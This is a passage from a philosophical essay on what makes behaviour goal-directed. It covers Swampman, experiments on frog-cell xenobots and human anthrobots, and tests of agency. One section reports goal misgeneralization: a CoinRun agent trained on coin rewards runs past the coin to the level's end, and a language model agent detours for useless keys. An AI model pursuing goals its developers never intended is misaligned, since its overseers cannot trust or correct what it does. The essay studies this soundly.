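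This looks like a disagreement about a word. Millikan recalls a similar one from William James, whose friends argued over whether a man who circles a tree has gone round a squirrel that keeps turning to face him. The man has been north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never behind it. Being on every side of an animal in the first sense usually goes with having been behind it, just as goal-directed behavior usually goes with a history of selection. In *On Swampkinds* she argues that the dispute over Swampman is more than verbal, because a science of human beings could not include him. But two people can agree that he falls outside that science and still disagree about whether he is trying to get warm.

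If Davidson had a leaking heart valve, Swampman would have one too and would get breathless on the stairs. On the historical account, only Davidson's valve was defective, because Swampman's has no history that gives it a function. Yet a surgeon would presumably offer both men the same operation. Defenders of the compromise can explain why, since the leak makes it harder for Swampman's body to maintain itself. But they cannot say that his valve is malfunctioning, as most surgeons would. If that seems wrong, the selected-effects account has missed something about malfunction, even though its explanation of malfunction was one of the best reasons for adopting it.

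Millikan says that nothing about an accidental double could be defective or fail. On the compromise view, she is right about defects but wrong about failure. If Swampman reaches for a glass and knocks it over, he has failed to pick it up, even though his arm may be working perfectly well, and he will probably reach for it again. He can fail in this sense because of what he is doing now, even if there is no standard for how his arm ought to work.

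The compromise, which ties functions to history and goals to the present, is weakest when a goal involves a thought. Millikan holds that conscious intentions also have functions, which match what the intentions are about. If what an intention is about depends on selection, Swampman cannot intend to get a drink. Some human behaviour would then need the right history to have a goal, so Swampman's walk to the kitchen would have no goal, although his shivering would. Nanay's theory avoids this problem for simple actions. He thinks a brain state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it, and he explains that function by what would improve fitness. Swampman can then represent the position, size and weight of a cup well enough to pick it up. Nanay does not extend the theory to beliefs and desires.

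Millikan's objection to doing without history is strongest for goals that concern a particular person. Swampman looks for Davidson's wife when he gets home. He might walk past her if she were in disguise, or greet her sister Elise by mistake if Elise were in the garden. If we say he is looking for whoever would usually set off this response, the answer depends on which situations we include. There may be a lookalike in Australia whom he would greet just as warmly if she came to the door. His present tendencies are consistent with looking for either woman, much as the cat's crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse or a clockwork toy. Davidson would have been looking for his wife in particular because he had met and married her. That history took place within his own lifetime, so Millikan needs a further argument to show that his ancestors' history matters as well.

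## What constructs built from frog cells do without a history of selection

Since 2020, biologists have built small living things, usually called xenobots, that have no ancestors of their own kind. They take cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and let them form a body that crawls or swims around a dish. Unlike the imaginary Swampman, xenobots aren't accidental duplicates, because people arrange for them to form and their cells come from ordinary frogs. But frogs never live as free-swimming balls of skin, so natural selection cannot have favoured earlier xenobots for what they did. If a xenobot has a goal that no frog has, proponents of the historical account have a real case to explain.

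To make the simplest kind of construct, researchers cut a patch of stem cells from the top of an early frog embryo and keep it in weak salt water. Over five days the patch develops into a ball of skin covered with cilia, tiny beating hairs that propel it. The same thing happens if the researchers first separate the cells and then let them touch again. The ball typically swims in a spiral for 10 to 14 days, living on energy stores from the mother frog's egg, and then falls apart. Researchers can also carve the tissue into other shapes or add heart muscle. *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, reports that the inventors disagree about the name "xenobot": Sam Kriegman applies it to all such reconfigurable organisms, Michael Levin uses it for a "proto-organism" that frog cells form by default, and Douglas Blackiston avoids it.

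### Crawling

A computer program designed the first xenobots, described in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020). The program started with random arrangements of two kinds of block, one passive like skin and one that contracts like heart muscle. It simulated each arrangement, deleted those that travelled the shortest distance and replaced them with altered copies of the better ones. After 100 separate runs, the researchers chose a design that still worked when the timing of the contractions varied at random, and built six copies from frog cells. They prevented cilia from forming so that only the heart muscle could move the constructs.

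In 27 ten-minute recordings, the constructs crawled in the direction that the simulation had predicted. The team then turned all six upside down, and the constructs travelled a much shorter distance, as the simulated design did.

The team turned the constructs over to show that their movement came from the design and not from chance, but the trial also tests persistence. A beetle on its back kicks until it is upright and then walks on, whereas the upside-down xenobots did not compensate for being turned over. The simulation predicted the direction of travel even though its muscle blocks contracted with random variations in timing, so the shape of the body was enough to explain the direction, without any correction along the way. Covering a long distance was the researchers' goal, which they had given to the program as a standard for choosing designs, and the crawling constructs produced that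 outcome much as a clockwork toy does.

### Closing a wound

Repair is better evidence of a goal. The crawling xenobots closed cuts in their tissue, and *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) reported the same ability in balls that swim with cilia. According to the review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, the researchers cut about halfway through each ball with a scalpel. Cells moved towards the wound and its edges contracted. Within 15 minutes the wound had closed and the ball was round again. None of the xenobots died.

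This is a disturbance followed by a return to the earlier state, as Nagel's account requires. But a notched drop of oil also becomes round again, and surface tension is part of why xenobots are round. As with the ball in the bowl, a useful question is whether the disturbance controls a separate supply of energy. Cells that crawl and contract use their own fuel, so the wound seems to trigger an active response. An experimenter could check this by giving the xenobot a drug that stops its cells from contracting. If the wound then stayed open, surface tension alone could not be closing it.

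It is less clear whether the repair is directed at a particular shape or just an unbroken surface, since the two are hard to tell apart in a ball of skin. Carved xenobots would make a better test. If someone cut an arm off one and the arm grew back, the repair would be directed at the carved shape. If the stump only healed over, an unbroken surface would be the better description. So far the evidence supports only the goal of an unbroken surface.

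### Gathering loose cells

The most famous xenobot experiment seems to show them reproducing. Earlier teams had noticed that swimming xenobots push loose particles into heaps as a side effect of their movement. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, replaced the particles with frog stem cells. They put 12 xenobots, each containing about 3,000 cells, into a dish 6 centimetres wide with about 60,000 loose cells. As the xenobots moved, they pushed some of these cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop over five days into new balls that could swim using cilia. The team moved the new balls to a fresh dish of loose cells, where they could also make piles.

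In four of five trials, the xenobots produced one new generation, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to swim. When the team left loose cells in a dish without any xenobots, no new xenobots formed, so the parents' movement made a difference.

The team then used a program to search for a better body shape. It simulated groups of nine xenobots, counted how many generations each shape produced, and kept altered copies of the best shapes. The best shape that the team could build was a C with a narrow opening that traps loose cells. Real C-shaped xenobots produced larger offspring than the ball-shaped ones did. They also produced an average of 3 new generations instead of 1.2, and reached four in one trial.

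These measurements show how many offspring formed and how large they were, but not whether the xenobots were trying to make them. The paper's summary for general readers describes the xenobots as able to "find and combine" loose cells. "Find" suggests a search, but xenobots could push cells together without searching, as someone swimming lengths in a pool may push floating leaves together without looking for any.

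As with the cat's crouching at the mousehole, we can ask what the xenobots' gathering depends on. It doesn't seem to depend on whether copies will result, since xenobots had already heaped up inert particles, which could never turn into anything. The shrinking generations are further evidence of this. Failure alone would be weak evidence, since an old cat may miss every mouse, but we would expect a system directed at making copies to adjust when its piles were too small, for example by adding more cells to one pile before starting another. Nothing in the results suggests that the xenobots did this.

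The size of the offspring seems to depend on how many loose cells a parent of a given shape can push together. One result might look like regulation, in which something keeps the size steady as conditions change. When the team tripled the density of loose cells from 50 to 150 per square millimetre, the offspring of ball-shaped parents were hardly any larger. But the C-shaped parents made larger offspring from cells at similar densities, and each generation was smaller than the last.

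Xenobots would probably rebuild a pile that someone scattered, because they would keep swimming and pushing, but this alone would not show that making piles is their goal. If their cilia beat the same way whether or not there is a pile, the missing pile doesn't affect how they use their energy, and they rebuild it only because they carry on as before. Filming the xenobots before and after someone scattered a pile could settle this. If they turned back towards the scattered cells more often than chance would predict, there would be a good case that they have a goal.

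### Constructs from human airway cells

*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes constructs similar to xenobots, called anthrobots, made from the airway cells of adult humans. The team grew single cells in a gel for two weeks, and each cell divided to form a hollow ball with cilia on the inside, as in an airway. After the team dissolved the gel and moved the balls into a liquid, the cilia were on the outside within about a week, and many balls began to swim. This suggests that xenobots may not owe their abilities to the fact that frog embryos are unusually good at healing.

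Of 2,281 balls, about half never moved in three weeks of observation, although most of these had cilia. The team filmed about 200 of the swimmers for five hours and divided their tracks into 30-second periods. A statistical method sorted the periods into four groups by how straight or circular the movement was. The anthrobots swam in lines in one group, in circles in another and along curves in a third, while the fourth group was mixed. How an anthrobot moved was closely related to its shape and to where its cilia were.

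This careful description of how anthrobots move doesn't show that they have a goal. A ball with cilia on one side may swim straight just because of where the cilia are. To find a goal, an experimenter would have to put something in the dish and see whether the anthrobots' paths changed.

Another experiment came closer to this. The team scratched a gap about half a millimetre wide in a sheet of human nerve cells, and the cells grew back across it where anthrobots lay. According to University of Illinois' *Living robots made from human cells may induce neuron healing*, the researchers placed clusters of anthrobots across the gap themselves, so the result doesn't show that anthrobots seek out wounds. Within three days, tissue grew beneath the clusters but not elsewhere along the scratch. Fierce Biotech's *Fascinating and completely unexpected* reports that the clusters consisted mainly of anthrobots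 that wiggle or swim in circles, because these were less likely to leave the wound. Starch and silicon did not have the same effect, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Tiny ‘Robots’ Made From Human Cells Show Wound-Healing Potential*, so the anthrobots were probably doing more than holding the two sides together. How they do it is unknown. Helping a wound to heal also doesn't show that anthrobots have healing as a goal, since a medicine can do the same without having one. The claim that they pursue healing would be much stronger if anthrobots released at the far side of the dish gathered at the scratch, and moved to a new one when someone made it elsewhere.

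Some writers claim much more than these results show. *Wetware network-based AI*, for instance, lists agency, persistence and goal-orientation among the capacities of xenobots. The wound-closing experiment gives some support for persistence, but the crawling and gathering experiments give very little.

### Levin and Resnik's test

Levin, who took part in all of these experiments, and the bioethicist David Resnik defend a general account of goals. In the second part of a two-part article, *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) hold that a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools, such as control theory and behavioural science, work well for predicting and controlling it. They apply this to cells, robots, computer programs and companies, regardless of origin. They regard history as a distal explanation. It can explain how a network of cells came to work as it does, but the information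 now in the network explains what it will do next.

To have a goal, a system must at least show persistence and plasticity, so a thermostat has one and a lump of granite does not. More capable systems may also learn, plan or reason. Levin and Resnik do not offer necessary and sufficient conditions, because they think "goal-directed" covers a family of related cases that share no single feature.

The account has practical appeal because someone who knows what a system tends to bring about can leave the details to the system. Levin and Resnik mention an experiment in which a one-day treatment led a leg to regrow over the next year and a half, without anyone having to direct each cell. They regard getting such a large result from so little effort as a sign that an experimenter has understood a system at the right level.

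They also insist on experiments that disturb the system, because complicated behaviour alone does not show that it has a goal. In one of their best examples, a flatworm's head degenerates in a barium solution, but the worm soon grows a new head that can tolerate barium. It does this by increasing the activity of only a handful of genes. In another example, newts with extra sets of chromosomes have much larger cells, yet their bodies are still the right size and shape. Newt cells usually cooperate to form a kidney tubule, but they can also form one by bending. In both examples the animal reaches its usual outcome by an unusual route after a disturbance, which the gathering experiment does not show.

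Even so, Levin and Resnik cite the gathering of loose cells as a case of novelty, in which a system finds a new way to achieve a goal. They say that xenobots replicate like this when the usual way for frogs to reproduce "is not available to them". This assumes that xenobots have the goal of reproducing and have found another way to achieve it. Their own test gives little reason to think so. A physics simulator made it possible to predict and improve the gathering, and found the C shape by trying out bodies in a virtual dish. Under their account, the gathering should be described in mechanical terms until someone predicts it better by treating copies as the xenobots' goal.

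An experimenter's success with control theory could be evidence that a system has a goal, or having a goal could consist in that success. Levin and Resnik's wording often suggests the second, and they call the detection of agency "observer-dependent (not objective)". If a goal existed only when somebody had tools that worked, flatworms would have acquired goals when biologists learned to experiment on them.

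More plausibly, a system has a goal if such tools *would* give good prediction and control to anyone who used them properly. This fits better with their view that experiments can disprove claims about goals. It also makes their account a version of the system-property view, because whether the tools would work depends on how the system is organized now.

### What the cells inherited

Historical theorists can reply that xenobots do have a history of selection, because their cells have one. Selection presumably favoured frogs whose skin closed over a wound and whose heart cells beat together. In the crawling xenobots, the heart cells began beating in sync without help from the researchers, as they would in a frog. The cilia of the swimming xenobots also develop normally, without genetic changes. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* points out that the same unaltered frog genome can lead to a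 tadpole in one setting and a xenobot in another.

This reply works well for wound closing. The cells at the edge of a cut behave as such cells do in embryos, and that behavior helped earlier frogs survive. A historical theorist can therefore accept that a xenobot's repair has a purpose, and the case doesn't refute the selected-effects account that Swampman was meant to challenge.

The reply doesn't extend easily to what the whole construct does. Cilia on an embryo's skin beat and move water over the embryo. The same beating moves a xenobot through the water, but selection didn't favour it for that. Millikan's notion of a derived function covers a flatfish's new pattern because earlier flatfish benefited from matching many different seabeds. For it to cover a xenobot's swimming, earlier frogs would have to have benefited from patches of their skin coming loose and swimming away, and there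 is no reason to think any did.

So gathering loose cells, the best-known thing that xenobots do, has no selected effect in a xenobot that forms by itself. This would be a problem for the historical account if the gathering clearly had a goal, but the system-property account gives no good reason to say that it has one either, so the two accounts agree about this behavior.

The C-shaped xenobots do have a history of selection, though it took place inside a computer. Each version of the program began with 16 random shapes, and the shapes that produced more generations left more copies, with alterations. The team built the C shape because of what its simulated predecessors had done, so by Wright's formula the C shape is for gathering cells. The plain balls also gather cells, less well, but their roundness isn't for that. Yet neither kind of xenobot seems to adjust its movements to gather more.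 Selection gave the C shape a function without giving the xenobot a goal, as a clockmaker does with a clock.

The two accounts would disagree about a construct that kept returning to a state which had never helped any ancestor, such as a carved xenobot that regrew its arm. Levin's two-headed flatworms, which grew two heads again after later cuts, are close to an example. Selection favoured regrowth in flatworms because it restored a normal, one-headed body. A historical theorist can reasonably say that regrowth has malfunctioned in the two-headed worms. But to predict what a worm will grow after the next cut, one has to look at its present electrical state, because two worms with the same genes and ancestors will return to different forms if their cells are in different states.

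Ancestry therefore helps explain why the cells can repair anything at all, but it does much less to determine which form they restore. The form they restore is what most resembles a goal.

### Parts and wholes

The historical reply moves from what cells are for to what a whole construct is doing. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, warn against moving carelessly in the other direction. They use "metonymic fallacy" for the mistake of crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. For example, biologists can usefully say that the heart is for pumping blood, but Bourrat and Barron think that if anything here has a goal, it is the animal.

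Bourrat and Barron also distinguish weak from strong teleology. A system is weakly teleological if it can keep itself going, even though physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything it does. A strongly teleological system would do things that only goals could explain, even in principle. They reject strong teleology as incompatible with physical science. Nobody has found a xenobot doing anything that its cells and their interactions could not explain, so nothing about xenobots requires strong teleology.

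To find out which level a goal might belong to, Bourrat and Barron propose moving a thing to a random place in its normal surroundings and asking whether it could still maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce. A single-celled organism usually could, and so could a hive of honeybees. A human gene could not, because it needs a particular place among the cell's copying machinery. Most organs would also fail, because they need to be connected to the right blood vessels and nerves. Passing the test only makes a thing a candidate for having goals, and Bourrat and Barron deliberately leave open what else it would need.

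The result for xenobots depends on what counts as their surroundings. Bourrat and Barron discuss two similar cases, lab-grown meat and organoids, which are small organ-like structures grown from stem cells. Both fail if the surroundings are the whole laboratory, since they need very specific conditions to survive. A xenobot left on the bench would fail too. In a dish of salt water, it can swim anywhere and heal its wounds until its stores run out, but it can't make copies unless people supply fresh stem cells.

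Some stretches of DNA, called nonautonomous retrotransposons, can likewise spread through a genome only if other stretches provide the enzymes. Bourrat and Barron count them as candidates only when the enzymes are present. By the same reasoning, a xenobot might become a candidate when someone adds loose cells to its dish. That would be strange if the goal in question is closing a wound, which a xenobot does the same way with or without loose cells. The test deals with survival and reproduction, so it can miss a more limited goal that a thing pursues while it lasts.

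When a tadpole's skin heals, one could say the goal belongs to the tadpole, because the repair helps keep it alive. A xenobot's repair doesn't keep a frog alive, so its goal, if it has one, must belong to the xenobot or to the separate cells. Levin and Resnik require a collection of parts to pursue something on a different scale from what the parts pursue. An experimenter could look for this by watching cells on the far side of the xenobot while a cut closes. If only the cells at the edge of the cut respond, each to its immediate neighbours, the repair may involve many small goals and no larger one. If distant cells also change what they do, and stop when the xenobot is whole again, there is good reason to say the xenobot has the goal of staying in one piece.

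## A program whose training and behaviour point to different goals

The C-shaped xenobots got their shape from selection inside a computer. Many computer programs have a similar history, because their developers train them by rewarding some results and not others. A developer can look up every reward a program received, whereas biologists have to infer why zebras have stripes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated early on that such a program can pursue something its developers did not intend.

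### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to control the character by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a program so that moves leading to reward become more likely. The program practised for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

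The researchers then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The program still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They got the same result when they repeated the training from other random starting points.

The program still touched many coins, since a coin may lie in its path by chance. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the trained program got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline program got it in 55.50 per cent. It suggests that the trained program may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

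More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later reached coins anywhere in the level. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that a standard method, which trains programs on randomly varied levels, still produced wrong goals in simple grid worlds. Methods based on regret, the gap between a program's score and the best possible score, were more robust but didn't find the ideal policy in every case.

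### What each account says the goal was

Moving the coin is the same kind of test as the one that showed whether the cat was after the mouse or the bowl of cream. The program's course hardly depends on where the coin is, so on the system-property account its goal was not the coin. Its goal might have been to reach the end of the level, to reach the wall, or to get further to the right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by making the end wall permeable. The program went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "as far right as possible" describes its behaviour best.

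Getting further right is an odd goal, because the program can never finish achieving it. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the pile has a similar goal, and it corrects its course. A good test would be to put the program in a dead end where it has to go back to the left for a while before it can get further right. If it turned round, it would be directed at getting further right, but if it kept pushing against the dead end, it would have little more than a habit of pressing one button.

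The historical account alone does not settle whether the goal was reaching the coin or moving right. Only the coin earned points, but moving right took the character to the end of the level, which brought it to the coin. Each of these effects helped training to favour moving right, just as moving blood and delivering oxygen both helped hearts to spread. Under Neander's rule of choosing the most direct effect, the goal would be moving right. Someone who cares more about what the developers rewarded would pick the coin.

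The record of rewards isn't enough to determine which goal the program has. In the imaginary animals with strong or loud hearts, selection could favour pumping over noise because some loud hearts were weak. But in CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the end, so "go to the coin" and "go to the end" fitted the rewards equally well. Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a maze where they rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line. Those rewards didn't favour colour over shape, but when the program was offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

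A historical theorist can reply that the coin caused the reward and the wall did not. If someone had moved the coin during training, the reward would have moved with it. This is a good reason to say that the program's *function* is to collect coins, but a much weaker reason to say that collecting coins is its goal. A second program could get the same rewards on the same levels but, because its network began with different random numbers, go to the coin wherever it is. If the rewards determined the goal, both programs would have the same one, and we would expect the first program to turn towards a coin that it in fact runs past. A complete record of training, including the starting numbers and every adjustment, would distinguish the two programs, but only because we could work out from it what each program is like now.

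It is also unclear whether training counts as selection. Haidemariam warns in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) that historical theories of function apply only imperfectly to artificial systems, because people engineer the selection. The CoinRun training also adjusted one program repeatedly, whereas Millikan's rough definition requires copies of earlier things. In this respect, the training is more like the learning of Perry's animal, which keeps the movement that opens its box, than like the evolution of a species.

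The program is also awkward for Okasha's suggestion about inner representations. Its two main parts are an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. These estimates guide the actor's training, so the critic seems the best place to look for a representation of the goal. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it, so if the critic represents the goal, the program runs past its goal every time.

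### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. Let *p* be the chance that the mouse goes the way it tries to go, and *q* the chance that the cheese is on the right. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

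*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*),

because it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. This gives the following results:

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |

An agent that wants cheese will try right in the first case and left in the other two, if it has a chance to learn about the change, for example over many trials. In the last case, it tries left because it will probably slip to the right.

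The same method can distinguish ends from means. Suppose an experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it keeps the same rule even when the rule has the opposite effect. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat in the earlier calculation will respond to a temperature of 19 °C by removing heat at 0.9 kW, and will remove it faster as the room gets colder. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

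They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is fixed after training, so a finished program would behave the same way even if its actions had different effects. But the training process would have produced a different policy with those effects, so it counts as an agent.

In CoinRun, the goal can also depend on what we count as the system. If the researchers had put every coin at the left-hand end and started the character on the right, training would presumably have produced a program that ran left. So the program and its training process, taken together, are directed at coins, while the finished program is directed at getting further right. These descriptions don't conflict, because they are about different systems. Much of the puzzle about which goal "the program" had comes from using that name for both.

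Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, but their definition of an agent doesn't support the historical account. A thermostat that came together by accident would have no designers who would have built it differently, so only a manufactured thermostat belongs to a larger system that adapts. On their definition, the goal belongs to that larger system, and the thermostat's past doesn't give the thermostat itself a goal. A system that can adapt by itself doesn't need a creation process to be an agent. If Swampman found that the hot tap ran cold, he would soon turn the other one, so he is an agent by this definition even though he has no history of design or selection.

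The definition is also too strict to cover every kind of goal. In the 1940s, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. The frogs then struck downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct this. Like the thermostat with the rewired heater, they kept to a rule that had stopped working. Yet it would be strange to deny that an ordinary frog is trying to catch flies, since it turns towards a fly wherever the fly lands. Nagel's account allows for this because the frog compensates within a range of conditions that includes moving flies but not rotated eyes, just as the thermostat's range includes cold weather but not a heater that cools.

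### Whether the choice of boundary makes goals subjective

The thermostat is an agent within one boundary and not within another, so we might wonder whether it really has a goal. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that observers create goals by choosing boundaries. In her view, a system shows goal-directed behaviour when many possible starting states lead to only a few final states, so that its entropy falls. The laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state can't disappear and must move outside what the observer counts as the system.

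Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Ten molecules can start in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements between the chambers, but they all end up on the left. This suggests that the gas has the goal of gathering on the left. But the demon's memory now records where each molecule started, so it can be in any of 1,024 states. If we count the gas and the demon as one system, it has as many possible states at the end as at the beginning, so by the same reasoning it doesn't have that goal.

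Falling entropy is too weak a condition for having a goal. A cup of tea loses entropy as it cools and ends up at room temperature however hot it was, so it would qualify as much as the ball in the bowl. Still, the example illustrates the problem with boundaries well.

Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers. But, as with the reptile that moves between sun and shade, having to choose a boundary doesn't make the answer subjective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and may be moving at 200 km/h relative to the track, whatever anyone thinks. An observer can leave the demon outside the boundary, but can't choose what the gas then does. Samengo points out that if the demon stopped working at weekends, someone who expected the gas to keep gathering on the left would make bad predictions. She also accepts that agents are partly due to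 observers and partly due to the world.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further than this comparison with speed, arguing that the choice of boundary is only one of four arbitrary choices. We must also decide what counts as the source of an action, a meaningful goal and adapting. A rock, for instance, could be said to have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

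We can reject the second goal by experiment. If we replace the people watching the rock with people who are harder to convince, the rock will do nothing different. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* acknowledges that behaviour underdetermines a system's goal mainly when nobody intervenes. In CoinRun, two goals fitted everything the program did until someone moved the coin. We can also exclude empty goals by defining goals by their results. Otherwise, any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this by letting us restrict candidate goals to variables other than the system's own actions, such as where it ends up.

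The choice of what counts as adapting looks less arbitrary once we separate two meanings of the word. One is varying actions with the situation, which the trained CoinRun program does when it responds to an obstacle by jumping. The other is changing the policy itself, which the program would not do if the jump button stopped working. Which of these we call "adapting" may be a matter of choice, but the choice is only about wording, and a biologist or engineer can test for both.

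Some choices of what to include are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues warn that if a model leaves out an agent's actual goal, their method will instead label something that leads to it as the goal. If we described the CoinRun program's training without mentioning coins or points, we might conclude that the training was directed at the end of the level. Adding the coin to the description and moving it would reveal the mistake, so the choice of what to include is not arbitrary.

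A harder problem is how precisely to describe a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks whether a mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or no longer being hungry. We could test between any two of these answers, for example by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first. The paper is right that nobody could run all the experiments needed to separate every possible description. This limits how precisely we can specify a goal, but many descriptions are still plainly false. For example, the CoinRun program was not pursuing the coin, even if "the right-hand side" is not an exact description of its goal.

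### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness in large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. Their measure is

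(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor. This avoids confusing a model that pursues a goal with little skill with one that doesn't pursue it, a problem that also arose with the old cat that misses every mouse.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements contain random errors. The researchers first test separately how accurately the model can estimate a block's height, and use this to calculate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully in the full task. Suppose random pairs of blocks would make towers 15 cm tall on average, the model could achieve 17.4 cm, and it actually achieves 16.8 cm. It has then gained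 1.8 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 0.75.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most were not fully goal-directed, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging the models in the prompt helped only a little.

The calculation uses no information about how a model was trained. However, it starts from a goal that the researchers specify, so they can't use it to find out what else a model might be pursuing. In CoinRun, someone who tested only whether the program pursued the coin would have found that it did so poorly, and might have missed how well it pursued something else.

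*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a distraction that could reveal such a mismatch. The researchers asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move to a marked square on a grid, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key.

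They also examined the model's internal activity and found approximate information about the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. This is better evidence for an inner representation of a goal than the CoinRun critic provides, although reading a location from a system's activity doesn't by itself show that the system uses that information.

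The model's attraction to useless keys may come from training on text in which keys are usually worth having. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a program they trained in mazes with many chests and few keys. When keys became plentiful, the program went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it earned points only for chests. The researchers knew its training history and could use it to explain the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues could detect their model's attraction to keys without knowing its history, by comparing how it moved with a key on the grid and without one.

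## Romeo, iron filings and whether goals can be taken as basic

When a locked door blocked its way, the language model on the grid went to fetch the key. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James used detours of this kind to distinguish purposeful behaviour from mere attraction. He pointed out that iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and that if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo also walks straight towards Juliet when he can, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs over it or finds another way round. James concluded that "with the lover it is the end which is fixed", whereas the filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing stops them.

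The contrast between Romeo and the filings is less sharp than it sounds. In the 1910s the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler threw food over a wire fence to a dog. When the food landed some way off, she ran round the fence at once. When it landed just on the other side, she stood pushing her nose against the wire, much like the filings, although she presumably wanted the food just as much. Nahas adds that Romeo's end isn't really fixed either, since people give up goals or put other ones first. But James's point holds as long as Romeo is still trying to reach Juliet.

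Nagel would explain the difference by how Romeo and the filings are organized. The philosopher Denis Walsh thinks Romeo's goal itself explains his route, and that no description that leaves out goals could replace this explanation. If he is right, it may be a mistake to ask what goals consist in, and so to answer with either a history of selection or a present arrangement of parts.

### How a goal explains its means

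Walsh's *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) starts from a common view that a causal explanation needs two parts. One is an invariance relation, a stable link in which changing one thing changes another. For example, a cyclist who squeezes the brake harder stops sooner. The other is an elucidating description, which makes the link intelligible. For the brake, the description is that the lever pulls a cable, which presses the pads against the wheel. Walsh argues that explanations by goals have the same two parts.

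Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, spells out the link between goals and means. Suppose that a system *S* does *A* in order to reach *G*. Then, other things being equal:

- If reaching *G* had required *B* instead of *A*, *S* would have done *B*.
- If *S* had had a different goal, and that goal had required *B*, *S* would have done *B*.

If Romeo climbs the orchard wall because the gate is locked, then he would have walked through the gate had it been open. If he had been looking for Tybalt, who was in the town square, he would not have climbed the wall. An experimenter can test the claim about the gate by changing only the circumstances, and the claim about Tybalt by changing only the goal.

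Walsh uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity for the elucidating description. An axe has to be hard if it is to cut wood, and Romeo has to climb if he is to reach Juliet while the gate is locked. Fulda also allows means that are merely good enough. A cause explains its effect by producing it, whereas a goal explains a means because the system needs that means to reach the goal.

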